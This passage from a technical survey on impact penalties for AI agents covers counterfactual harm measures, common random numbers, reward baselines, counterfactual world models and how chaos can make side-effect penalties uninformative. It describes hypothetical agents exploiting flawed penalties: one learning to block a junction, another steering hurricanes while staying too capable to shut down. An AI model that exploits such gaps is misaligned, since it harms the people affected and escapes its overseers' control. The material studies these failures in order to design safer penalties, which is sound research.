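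To compute those limits, the designer must know the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data. If we know only that each of the two shelves has a breakage rate between 8% and 12%, moving the vase could change the outcome on up to 24% of visits.

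### Conventions that pick one answer

Most researchers avoid the range by assuming a particular function. The most common choice is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose. For each possible next state $i$, the program draws a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the state with the highest total:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_i \left[\log P(i \mid s_t, a_t) + g_i\right]$$

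This reproduces the right probabilities for every action. To find what another action would have led to, the program keeps the $g_i$ that fit the observed outcome and changes only the probabilities. The result can switch from state $i$ to state $j$ only if the new action multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than that of $i$. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. It rules out state 3 in their example, where the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before.

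Counterfactual stability is plausible for a treatment that shifts a patient's odds, but it can hide an impact. If the vase breaks 10% of the time under both actions, a model with this property implies that the choice of action never changes the outcome. It would miss the impact of an agent that stops the human from breaking the vase but breaks it itself just as often. For any yes-or-no outcome, counterfactual stability implies that an action which raises the breakage rate never saves a vase. The probability that the action changes the outcome is then as low as the two breakage rates allow. It equals the difference between them, which the designer could have computed without a counterfactual model.

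The model can also err in the opposite direction, depending on how the designer encodes the state. Suppose each state records the agent's position as well as the vase. If the agent takes one step to the left, every state it can then reach differs from every state it could have reached by standing still. The two sets of states have separate $g_i$, so the noise affecting the vase is independent between them. A harmless step then appears to change the vase 18% of the time, and the noise floor returns for every action except doing nothing. The designer can prevent this by giving the vase its own function and its own noise, separate from the agent's position.

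Lally and colleagues object to Gumbel-max for a different reason. In a small example, the data allow the counterfactual probability of one state to be anything from 0 to 1, while Gumbel-max gives 0.65. The ordinary probability of that state is 0.6. The state could have occurred on the observed occasion but didn't, and they find it odd that this should make it more likely in the imagined case. Adding a rule against this gives exactly 0.6, but that rule is also an assumption that no data can test.

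For continuous quantities such as traffic counts, *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez) uses models in which each outcome corresponds to exactly one value of the noise. The example above, with its count of 107 cars, used such a model. It gave a definite answer of 108 cars without the robot only because we assumed that the noise pushes the count in the same direction with and without the robot. If the noise pushes in opposite directions, 92 cars would have crossed without the robot, and the impact is 15 cars instead of one. Both assumptions fit the two bell curves equally well.

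### Counterfactual harm

The best-developed penalty of this kind measures harm to a person. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action $a$ with outcome $y$ as

$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, y^*) - U(a, y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is a default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have had on the same occasion, and $U$ is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are. The formula measures deviation from a baseline with the same noise, and counts only losses. The agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets the extra weight on harm.

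Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have the same survival rate, so any penalty based on averages is the same for both. But half of the people the second treatment kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. Richens and colleagues think that doctors would prefer the harmless treatment, and that an agent should too.

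Another of their examples comes closer to the noise problem. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalizes variance never chooses the trade, and if the penalty is heavy enough it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's fluctuations as its own effect. A penalty that uses an independently sampled baseline also does badly, with an expected loss of about $52 for the trade and $51 for cancelling. If the baseline instead has the same noise as the actual outcome, the expected loss is zero for the trade and still $51 for cancelling.

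Richens and colleagues also applied the measure to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to results from randomized trials. Compared with the most effective dose, a somewhat lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. But the 90% figure depends on the assumed causal model, since trials alone can't show which patients would have done better without the drug.

Dawid and Senn call the general approach "dangerously misguided". They point out that choosing the treatment with the higher recovery rate maximizes the number of people who recover, so any rule that chooses differently leaves more people ill. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Given these data, the treatment could harm anywhere from zero to 21% of patients, and the share who benefit is always 28 points higher than the share harmed. If harm counts three times as much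 as benefit, the treatment is clearly worthwhile if it harms no one (28 against 0) but not if it harms 21% (49 against 63). The decision then depends on the share harmed, which no trial can measure.

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, consider a person who has to fire either a six-chamber gun or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is safer. Suppose the six-chamber gun is the default, and saving a life by switching counts half as much as causing a death by switching. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves the person with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 6/42 is less than 5/42, so under this rule the person should keep the more dangerous gun.

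Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a courtroom. Suppose that demanding cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14% of defendants and causes the rearrest of another 12%. A judge may reasonably give more weight to the harm the court causes than to the harm it prevents. Koch et al. prove that such preferences are consistent, in the standard sense of decision theory, as long as they apply to complete lists of what would happen under each action. So the roulette example shows that the weights can be wrong for the situation, but not that the idea is incoherent.

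Comparing options two at a time can still lead to inconsistent choices. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives an example with three options for treating tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet no treatment leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics. Someone who always switches to an option that helps at least as many people as it harms can therefore keep cycling through the three. An impact penalty with one fixed baseline avoids this because it gives each action a single score, but a stepwise baseline might not, since it changes after every action.

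### When to hold chance fixed

The best argument for averages is that the agent has to choose before it knows how chance events will turn out. If moving the vase leaves every visitor's chance of breaking it at 10%, it seems harsh to penalize the agent because the vase now breaks on different visits. Medicine mostly works this way. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, observe that a doctor who prescribes a drug with the same average result as the standard one has met the standard of care, even if some patients would have done better on the old drug. Averages also ignore trivial changes in who is affected. If a robot delays one car by a second and a different driver then catches the red light, a same-noise comparison counts the change for both drivers, and in a chaotic simulator such changes spread to everything.

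There may also be no fact about what would have happened, if chance is a real feature of the world and not just our ignorance. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025), which proposes a compromise on this question, treats the outcomes of different actions as independent in that case. Moving the vase would then change the outcome 18% of the time, the same figure a sampled penalty gives.

The argument for holding chance fixed is that comparing averages lets an agent cause damage as long as it prevents an equal amount elsewhere. Few people would accept a robot that breaks one vase for every vase it saves. Tracking extra variables, such as whether the robot's arm touched the vase, can sometimes reveal the damage, but the same-noise comparison doesn't need them.

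When the function is unknown, a cautious designer might penalize the most harm that the data allow. Richens and colleagues suggest using this upper limit, which guarantees that the agent never accepts more harm per unit of benefit than the designer intended. For the vase, though, the limit is 10% for any action that leaves the breakage rate at 10%, as if the agent had caused every break, while doing nothing still scores zero. The penalty therefore has a noise floor for every action except inaction, and would make the agent passive in the same way as errors in learned values.

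Conditioning on what the agent can observe is a more useful compromise. The program compares averages over visits like this one, for example those where the visitor is carrying a large bag, rather than over all visits. If the bag raises the chance of a break from 10% to 60%, the baseline for that visit is 60%. Less is left to chance as the program observes more about the occasion, and if it could predict both outcomes perfectly, the two comparisons would agree. The designer can estimate these averages from ordinary data, without assuming anything about $q$. Going further is harder because, according to Koch and colleagues, data can determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility without extra assumptions only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the outcome under each action. The absolute difference between two counts is not such a sum.

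In a simulator, the same-noise comparison is the better choice if the code gives each real source of chance its own random draws, so that one visitor's clumsiness doesn't depend on how many steps the robot has taken. The designer should also check whether the penalty changes much under another function with the same probabilities, such as one that puts the segments in a different order. If it does, part of the penalty depends on how someone wrote the simulator, and the difference in averages is safer.

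## Getting the same precision from fewer simulations

Holding chance fixed also helps a designer who only wants the difference in averages. With independent draws, the designer needs 800 pairs of simulated hours to detect a robot that turns back one driver an hour. If the two simulations in each pair use the same random draws, a few pairs may be enough.

### Common random numbers

Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers. Let $X$ be the count with the robot and $Y$ the count without it, both with standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of their difference is

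$$\text{Var}(Y - X) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(X, Y) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The covariance, Cov, measures how far the two counts rise and fall together. Dividing it by $\sigma^2$ gives the correlation $\rho$, which lies between −1 and 1. Setting the robot's shift $\delta$ equal to two standard errors, as before, gives the number of pairs:

$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2} = 800\,(1-\rho)$$

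| Correlation between the two counts | Variance of the difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 300 | 1,200 |
| 0 (independent draws) | 200 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 8 |

With a correlation of 0.99, a penalty that examines every step of a thousand-step episode needs 16,000 simulated hours instead of 1.6 million.

Such high correlations are realistic for small effects. Suppose the simulator contains 10,000 residents, and each has a 1% chance of driving through the junction in a given hour. The number of drivers then averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The robot has a 1% chance of turning back each driver. If both simulations use the same random draws for each resident, the counts differ only by the number of drivers the robot turns back, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1. The correlation is then 0.995, and the formula gives four pairs,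 although the rule of two standard errors isn't reliable with so few.

Sharing the draws doesn't change the expected difference, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages however the program pairs the runs. This holds only for signed differences. If the program takes the absolute value of each pair's difference before averaging, the expected score is 11.31 with independent draws and 1 with shared ones. Taking absolute values with shared draws gives a same-noise penalty, which depends on how the programmer wrote the simulator. With a difference in averages, two simulators with the same probabilities give the same answer, though one may need more runs than the other.

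Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, noted that the technique worked well in a broad range of models, but that researchers had proved its advantage only for a rather limited class. It can also backfire. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports on a typical inventory model in which shared draws made the results of two policies negatively correlated, which increased the variance of the estimated difference. This could happen at the junction if rain normally brings more cars but the robot diverts traffic when it rains, so that the same rain raises one count and lowers the other. A short trial run can reveal the problem. If the variance of the paired differences exceeds the sum of the two counts' variances, independent draws are better.

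### Keeping the draws lined up

Starting both simulations from the same seed is not enough. Most programs take random numbers from one generator in a fixed order, so what each number is used for depends on how many the program has already taken.

Suppose the simulator takes two random numbers for each resident, one to decide whether they drive through the junction and one to set their speed. When the robot moves, the program takes one extra number to decide whether a wheel slips, which shifts every later number by one place. The numbers that decided who drives in the first simulation now set speeds in the second, and vice versa. The two counts are independent again, so the designer again needs 800 pairs.

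If the robot's move uses two extra random numbers, the problem is harder to notice. Each resident then gets the numbers that would have gone to the next resident, so the total hardly changes. But a penalty calculated from each resident's behavior would count about 200 changed plans, caused only by the simulation drawing numbers to decide whether a wheel slipped.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in epidemic models. In their example, the program draws an incubation time only for people who become infected. If a vaccine protects the first person, the program skips that draw, so the second person's infection depends on a different random number, even though nothing in the model connects the two people. They suggest testing for this with a placebo vaccine. If it changes any outcome, the draws are misaligned, but identical outcomes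 don't prove that the draws are aligned.

Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "resident 412, drives through the junction, hour 7". The order of the draws then no longer matters, so an extra event gets its own number without changing the others.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) get a similar result with separate streams of random numbers in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Each type of decision has its own generator, which the program moves to a new position at every time step, and each simulated person has a fixed place in the list of numbers drawn. The two simulations may have different numbers of births, so the program derives a newborn's place from a parent's draw. For an event between two people, such as an infection, it combines a number drawn for each of them.

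Klein and colleagues tested the method on three disease models. The comparison runs also shared seeds but used a single generator. The table shows the factor by which separate streams reduced the number of simulations needed for the same standard error.

| Quantity | Small or early effect | Large or late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Maternal deaths prevented, at 10% and 90% coverage | 38 | 3 |
| Infections prevented by a vaccine, at 5% and 90% coverage | more than 10 | about 1.2 |
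| HIV infections prevented, after 5 and 50 years | 24 | 1.4 |

The savings were largest for small effects over short periods. A large intervention changes so many lives that the two simulations diverge, and a small one has the same result over many years. This suits an impact penalty, which mostly evaluates single actions, provided the rollouts are not too long.

Aligned draws also removed some false harms. In the maternal health model, the treatment program could only save lives, and with aligned draws it always reduced maternal deaths. With a single generator, it appeared to increase them in some pairs. A penalty that counts only losses, calculated pair by pair, would have counted those apparent extra deaths against the agent.

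Reusing random numbers across simulations requires deciding which events in one run count as the same events in another. Vivarium's *Common Random Numbers*, part of the documentation for a simulation framework, explains that the program needs a way to identify simulated people that doesn't depend on the run. Buffalo and colleagues give a harder case, in which a patient's appointment is with one nurse in the first simulation and another in the second. The patient keeps the same random number if it is tied to the appointment, but gets a new one if it is tied to the pair of people. The same problem arises at the junction if the robot delays a car by a minute. If the label for each random number includes the minute, the driver gets different numbers from then on, so it is better to label them by trip.

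### Control variates

A designer who can't replay chance may still be able to measure some of it. A control variate is a measured quantity that rises and falls with the outcome and has a known average. Suppose a sensor counts the cars $Z$ that leave the highway at the nearest exit. The program replaces the junction count $X$ with

$$X - c\,(Z - E[Z]), \qquad c = \frac{\text{Cov}(X, Z)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

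This value of $c$ lowers the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the junction count and the sensor's count. If $r$ is 0.9, the designer needs 152 hours with the robot and 152 without it, instead of 800 of each.

The adjustment leaves the estimate unbiased if the designer fixes $c$ in advance and uses the correct average for $Z$. When comparing hours with and without the robot, the average cancels, so the designer doesn't need to know it. But the robot must not affect the sensor. Suppose both counts have a standard deviation of 10, so that $c$ is 0.9, and the robot makes one fewer driver leave the highway. The adjustment then cancels 0.9 of the one-car effect, and the robot appears almost harmless. Estimating $c$ from the same hours also adds a small bias, which the designer can avoid by estimating $c$ from other hours.

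### Reward baselines that account for luck

Policy gradient methods, a class of learning algorithms, use a similar correction. They make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, after subtracting a reward baseline to reduce the variance. This baseline is usually the average reward the agent can expect from its current state, and is unrelated to the baseline of an impact penalty.

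This average can't account for outside luck, such as the strong teammate in the soccer example. In *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to send each arriving computing job to one of two servers. If a burst of large jobs follows, the queues grow and the reward is poor, even if the agent chose the right server. Their baseline is the average reward given the full sequence of later arrivals, which the training program can use afterward even though the agent can't know it when it acts. In this example, the variance of the learning updates fell by a factor of 50, and the trained agent earned 33% more reward.

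Subtracting such a baseline doesn't bias the updates, provided the outside events don't depend on the agent's actions. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and $b(s,z)$ is the reward baseline given the outside events $z$, its average contribution to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla \log \pi(a|s)\; b(s,z) = b(s,z)\,\nabla \sum_a \pi(a|s) = 0$$

where $\nabla$ is the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. The sum of the probabilities is always 1, so its derivative is zero. The baseline can therefore include job arrivals, but not the later length of the queues, which depends on where the agent sent the job.

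Mao and colleagues learn this baseline most efficiently when they can repeat the same outside events. They trained either a separate network for each of ten sequences of events or a single network that adapts to a new sequence after a few runs. Reward increased by anywhere from 25% to a factor of three for simulated robots in random wind, on floating tiles, or following a moving target.

Mesnard and colleagues' method, counterfactual credit assignment, doesn't need a separate record of outside events. A network summarizes the whole episode, including everything after the action. Training pushes this summary to predict the reward while containing nothing that would help another network guess the agent's action. If the summary is independent of the action, given the state, the updates are unbiased, and the reward minus its baseline varies no more than with the ordinary baseline.

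The method was much better than standard training when luck dominated the reward. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later for 1 point. In between, it collected apples worth either 1 or 10 points each, depending on the episode. A standard method needed about three billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time, while agents with the new baseline quickly learned to do so.

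If the summary reveals the action, the baseline includes part of the action's effect, and in the extreme case all actions look equally good. Mesnard and colleagues observed a mild form of this problem in a simple choice task with almost no noise, where the agent performed worse because the algorithm attributed part of the reward to chance. An impact penalty with the same problem would attribute the agent's own damage to chance.

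### Editing a recorded episode

An ordinary world model is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. To evaluate a different action, it has to generate a new future, including everyone else's behavior. Kim and colleagues propose a counterfactual world model, which also receives a record of what actually happened and predicts what would have happened after a different action with the same randomness. They compare the ordinary model to a program that generates pictures and the counterfactual model to one that edits them.

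The editing works one step at a time:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the program records every state and action.
2. The program goes back to one of the recorded states and chooses another action.
3. The model receives this state and action, along with the recorded transition, and predicts the alternative next state.
4. The policy chooses an action in the predicted state. The model predicts the following state, this time using the recorded transition for that step, and so on to the end.

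Kim and colleagues build such models in two ways. If they have a simulator that can repeat its random draws, they generate pairs of transitions with the same draws but different actions, and train a network to predict one transition from the other. After that, they no longer need the simulator.

If they have only ordinary recordings, they train a diffusion model, which generates each new frame by gradually turning random noise into a picture. They then run it backward from a recorded frame and the actual action to recover the noise that would have produced that frame. To get the edited frame, they run the model forward from this noise with a different action. If the backward run is exact, the edit can be correct even when the model is wrong about how likely each kind of luck is, because the same error enters both runs and cancels. The edit is then correct for one function that fits the environment's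 probabilities, which may not be the true function.

A counterfactual model is easier to learn than an ordinary one when luck is complicated and the action's effect is simple, because it can take the luck from the record instead of learning how luck is distributed. Kim and colleagues prove bounds for a learner that chooses from a finite set of candidate models, one of which is correct. With a thousand candidates, the counterfactual model's guarantee for the first step is better than any guarantee possible for an ordinary model if luck can take at least about 270 different values and there are at least that many training pairs. They also prove an advantage if luck can move the next state about 39 times as far as the choice of action can. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the advantage may appear even when luck varies much less.

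### What the edited episodes achieved

Kim and colleagues train agents on groups of one real episode and usually three edited ones. The reward baseline for each episode is the average reward of the other three. They compare this with an older method that does the same with independent futures.

In the simplest test, the agent receives a number from −10 to 10 and should answer with the same number. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to its answer before scoring. The table shows the variance of the learning updates at the start of training.

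| Noise $\sigma$ | Independent futures, simulator | Independent futures, learned model | Same luck, simulator | Same luck, learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| 30 | 18,794 | 18,539 | 1,551 | 1,551 |
| 60 | 268,276 | 265,281 | 5,989 | 5,987 |

With $\sigma = 60$, using the same random noise in the simulations being compared lowers the variance by a factor of 45. The learned counterfactual model did as well as the simulator, with a bias of at most 0.3% of the size of the true update. The ordinary model's bias was 179%, so its average error was larger than the true update itself.

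Next, they put up to 60 agents in the same environment and gave them all the same reward, so each agent's reward included noise from all the others. With a simulator, every update for 60 agents takes 181 interactions, which is one real interaction plus three alternatives for each agent. With the learned models, it takes only the real interaction. Each agent's counterfactual model learned better than its ordinary one, and the agents outperformed counterfactual credit assignment with the same number of real interactions.

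The most realistic test is the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player has to jump, duck or stand still as random obstacles approach. The model was built from recordings alone, by running a diffusion model backward. Agents trained with edited episodes hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for those trained on an ordinary model's independent futures. Much of this gap probably comes from a few failed training runs, since the higher figure has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points over fifteen runs. Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, hit 3.3% without any model.

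Kim and colleagues checked the edits in this game by giving the model the action the agent had really taken, which should reproduce the recorded frame. The average error was 0.37 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, compared with 1.89 for the ordinary model. Over eight steps, 9.9% of the edited frames still had a missing or invented obstacle. Doubling the number of diffusion steps lowered this to 3.9% but took almost twice as long.

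The recovered noise should contain no information about the action, but a small classifier identified the action from it 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. That information didn't seem to reach the edited frames. A classifier given an edited frame did no better at identifying the original action than one given only the preceding scene.

Sharing luck can increase the variance when luck decides which action is better. Kim and colleagues tested this with two actions, $a = 1$ and $a = -1$, and a reward that was mostly $a$ times a random $u$, also 1 or −1. This setup resembles the robot that diverts traffic only in the rain. Without any other luck, sharing $u$ gave 3.45 times the variance of independent draws. When they added luck that affects both actions equally, the two methods had the same variance once the added luck's standard deviation reached about 1.6, and sharing had the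 lower variance above that.

Adding more edits of the same episode also stops helping, because they all share the same random draw. For a fixed total number of episodes, groups of four to eight worked best. The same limit applies to an impact penalty. A hundred edits of one recorded hour may give a very precise estimate of the robot's effect in that hour, but not of its average effect over other hours.

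### What has to change for an impact penalty

Mao, Mesnard, Kim and their colleagues built their methods for learning from reward. A designer can use them unchanged to train an agent whose reward already includes a noisy penalty. They would speed up learning but leave the expected penalty, including its noise floor, the same. If that floor gives the robot a reason to block the junction, it will learn to do so sooner.

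To estimate the penalty itself, the designer has to compare the action with doing nothing, instead of with an average over the actions the policy might take, as a reward baseline does. If the penalty uses rollouts, the recorded future can't serve as either side of the comparison, because the agent kept acting in it. The program has to edit the record twice, once with the real action followed by idleness and once with idleness throughout. As in any comparison that uses the same noise on both sides, an idle agent gets a penalty of exactly zero, even if the model is inaccurate.

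The model also has to predict whatever the impact penalty measures. Training a network to predict reward doesn't require it to track a vase that has no effect on the reward. Kim and colleagues' model predicts the whole state, which makes it the easiest to adapt, but the missing obstacles show that it can lose a small object even when the prediction looks right overall.

"Unbiased" also means something different for a penalty. In the learning methods, it means that the update is right on average, which stays true after subtracting any number that is independent of the action, however badly that number predicts the reward. For a penalty, the difference itself has to be right. If the model's edits for inaction are on average half a car too low, the robot's effect is measured as half a car instead of one, and running more edits doesn't correct the error.

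Finally, the program has to average the signed differences over many draws of luck before removing the sign, and a single recorded episode provides only one draw. One solution is to train a network to predict the signed difference from the state and the action, then take the absolute value of its prediction. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* suggested learning this difference directly. Shared luck would make that much easier, because at the junction it would reduce the variance of the differences the network learns from, from 200 to about 1. Nobody seems to have trained an agent this way yet.

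### Coupled sampling from language models

A language model adds its own randomness because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. In an office simulation where language models play the agent's colleagues, the colleagues may answer the same emails from the agent differently in two runs.

The Gumbel-max method can repeat this kind of luck if the program stores its random numbers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of a student's writing by recording these numbers and reusing them with a changed input. Counterfactual stability also applies to tokens. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), a model chooses between two tokens and picks the one with a 60% probability. If the changed input raises that probability to 70%, the model always picks the same token again.

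*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) used shared randomness to compare models. For two Llama models of different sizes answering computer science questions, this took 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction rose to 75% for the most similar models and disappeared for very different ones. An impact penalty usually compares the same model after two slightly different inputs, so shared randomness should work well there.

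The saving applies to differences in average scores. Benz and colleagues also counted how often one model's answer beats another's, and that count depends on whether the models share the same luck. Suppose one model gives the better of two answers 60% of the time and another 50%. With independent luck, the stronger model wins 30% of comparisons and loses 20%. With shared luck, it wins 10% and never loses. The gap is 10 points either way, but rankings of three or more models can change. In one experiment, a Llama model and its compressed version tied for first place with independent luck, but the original ranked first alone with shared luck. For the same reason, an impact penalty that takes the absolute value of the difference within each pair also depends on whether luck is shared.

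*Cord* (2026), which trains a language model's decoding procedure, shares token luck between randomly chosen actions and gives the exact saving. If $m(u)$ is the average score over all actions with luck $u$, sharing lowers the variance of the difference by

$$2\,\text{Var}_u[m(u)]$$

This is never negative, so sharing can't reduce precision when the program picks both actions at random from the same distribution. An impact penalty compares one particular action with doing nothing, so the designer still has to check for a negative correlation.

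Coupling can also save work within each pair. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that two identical coupled answers don't need to be scored, because their difference is zero. The same idea can shorten rollouts. The program can stop once the agent is idle in both rollouts and their complete states are identical, because they will stay identical, provided the luck depends only on the event. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier learning method that also runs each alternative only until it merges with the original.

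The extra-draw problem also occurs in generated text. Benz and colleagues assign random numbers by token position, so adding one word to a reply changes the random numbers used for every later word. A designer could give each message its own seed, based on the sender and the conversation, so that the misalignment doesn't carry over into later messages.

### Choosing by what the designer can access

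With a simulator that accepts a seed, the designer should label every random event, run perhaps 50 pairs, and calculate the variance of the paired differences. That variance determines how many pairs the penalty needs. The programmer must be able to copy the simulator's full state at every step, and any library that makes its own random draws can cause the other draws to stop matching between paired runs. Klein and colleagues warn that an existing simulator may need substantial rewriting.

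If the simulator is too slow to run during training, the designer can use it once to generate pairs and train a counterfactual world model on them. Without a simulator, a diffusion model trained on recordings can provide the edits, but training is slower. In the dinosaur game, 100 updates took 75 minutes with edited episodes and 7 minutes with the game itself. With any learned model, the designer should improve its accuracy first, because shared luck reduces the variance but not the model's errors.

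If the designer has only logs, each hour shows the junction either with the robot or without it, so there are no pairs to correlate. The designer can instead use control variates, or compare hours with similar weather and arrivals. This works only if the logs include both kinds of hour under similar conditions. If the robot worked mainly when traffic was light, a simple comparison would make it look as if the robot had reduced traffic. The designer can do more with a language model's logs if they include the token probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to draw noise consistent with a text the model has already written, which the designer can then reuse with a different input. This recovers only the randomness in the model's choice of words, not in how people responded to them.

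## When chaos makes the penalty say nothing

Sharing random draws works well because two simulations that differ by one small action usually stay close. In a chaotic system they drift far apart after any action, however small. A penalty based on the distance between them may then be as large for a harmless action as for a disastrous one.

### Why every action can get the maximum penalty

*Low impact* describes two ways a penalty can fail to distinguish between actions, and one of them doesn't require chaos. If the penalty counts the variables that the agent affects, every action gets the same count, because even twitching a thumb slightly changes the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy. Subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which option is best, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

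A penalty on the size of the changes avoids this, since the pull on a distant atom is tiny. But chaos makes tiny changes large. If a butterfly's wings can change next year's weather, so can anything the agent does. The air molecules will end up somewhere else whatever the agent does, so the penalty gives it no reason not to put them where it wants them, for example in a hurricane over a particular city. *low impact* calls this chaotic permissiveness.

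Doing nothing still has a penalty of zero if the baseline repeats the same chance events. The agent then receives the same penalty for any action, harmful or not, as in the chaotic simulator at the junction.

Tests on an early version of the agent may not reveal the problem. A weak agent may model the world as a few objects with few causal links, so most of its actions seem to leave most of the world unchanged, and the penalty works as intended. A more capable agent may realize that everything it does disturbs the atmosphere. *low impact* warns that the penalty could then stop working, with the agent already too intelligent to be shut down.

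### Two ways to cool a data center

Daniel Filan's *test cases for impact regularisation methods* includes two based on this argument. In both, an agent has to cool a data center on a planet with chaotic weather.

In the Chaotic Weather case, the agent can do nothing, cool the data center normally, or start an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. Normal cooling and the ice age change the positions and momenta of the air molecules by the same amount. The agent should choose normal cooling, but a penalty based on individual molecules gives it no reason to do so. Filan suggests comparing averages over whole regions instead, because an ice age changes the average state of the air almost everywhere, while normal cooling changes it very little.

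In the Chaotic Hurricanes case, the most obvious total is the number of hurricanes, but penalizing changes in it doesn't help. Anything the agent does will move some hurricanes, but their number stays about the same. If the agent cools the data center normally, the hurricanes hit empty land of little economic value. It could also send them to industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data center easier to cool. The penalty is zero in both cases.

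To see which measures can distinguish these, imagine a coast with 100 regions, all equally likely to be hit by a hurricane. Each season, hurricanes hit ten of them. After any ordinary action, chaos makes the ten regions that are hit unrelated to the ten that would otherwise have been hit.

| What the agent does | Regions whose fate differs from the same-noise baseline | Changes in each region's long-run probability, added up |
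|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cools normally | 18 | 0 |
| Cools, and aims the hurricanes at ten industrial regions | 18 | 18 |
| Cools, and steers each hurricane back to where it would have gone | 0 | 0 |
| Cools, and prevents all hurricanes | 10 | 10 |

Two unrelated sets of ten regions out of 100 have one region in common on average. That leaves nine unmatched regions in each set, or 18 in total, whether or not the agent chose its ten regions deliberately. The same-noise comparison therefore can't distinguish normal cooling from an attack. Comparing probabilities does distinguish them, because normal cooling leaves every region with a 10% chance of being hit, while aiming the hurricanes raises that chance to 100% for ten regions and lowers it to zero for the other 90.

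Total variation between exact outcomes also fails if the program is given the starting state, because the distance is then 1, its maximum, after any action.

Measures of lost options can still detect an agent's impact in a chaotic world. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion, Krakovna points out that every action in such a world is irreversible, since the exact earlier state never returns. But if the measure includes an auxiliary goal of having intact vases, breaking a vase still makes that goal harder to achieve. This wouldn't work with randomly generated goals, because they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

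Filan is more pessimistic in the same discussion. The heat from a computer is enough to change the weather, and a program that makes people wait changes when they do things, whom they meet and which children they have. He suspects that a penalty can ignore such changes only if it represents the world much as people do when they judge what is valuable. If building that representation takes as much human input as teaching the agent human values, the designer could teach it those values instead. Filan calls this more of an impression than a belief. Krakovna expects that choosing a broad set of goals will not be easy, but will be easier than teaching the agent everything people value.

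### Counting only foreseeable effects

Naiff and Goel call chaos the "world model problem". They treat it as separate from choosing a baseline and choosing what to measure, because it remains even after the designer has picked the right variables. Lifting a finger now may change the weather in a way that eventually delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. People don't usually call this a side effect, so Naiff and Goel conclude that a penalty should count only predictable impact.

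This works because chaos increases the distance between two particular outcomes, but not between two forecasts. Applying the same process to two probability distributions never increases the total variation distance between them. In the earlier example, a temperature difference doubles every hour. If the robot's movement warms the air by a millionth of a degree, the temperature 20 hours later is about a degree different from what it would have been. But suppose the agent knows the starting temperature only to within a range 0.002 °C wide, with every value in it equally likely. The movement shifts that range by 1/2,000 of its width, so it changes the probability of any later weather event by at most 0.05 percentage points, however long the agent waits.

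The same is true of an extremely sensitive hurricane. Imagine that a hurricane forms whenever an odd number of small events occur, so that changing any one event always creates or prevents a hurricane. If the agent changes one event and the others are independent, with probabilities $p_i$, the probability of a hurricane changes by the size of

$$\prod_i (1 - 2p_i)$$

With 100 other events that each have a 5% probability, this is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 percentage points. If any of the other events is a fair coin toss, it is exactly zero.

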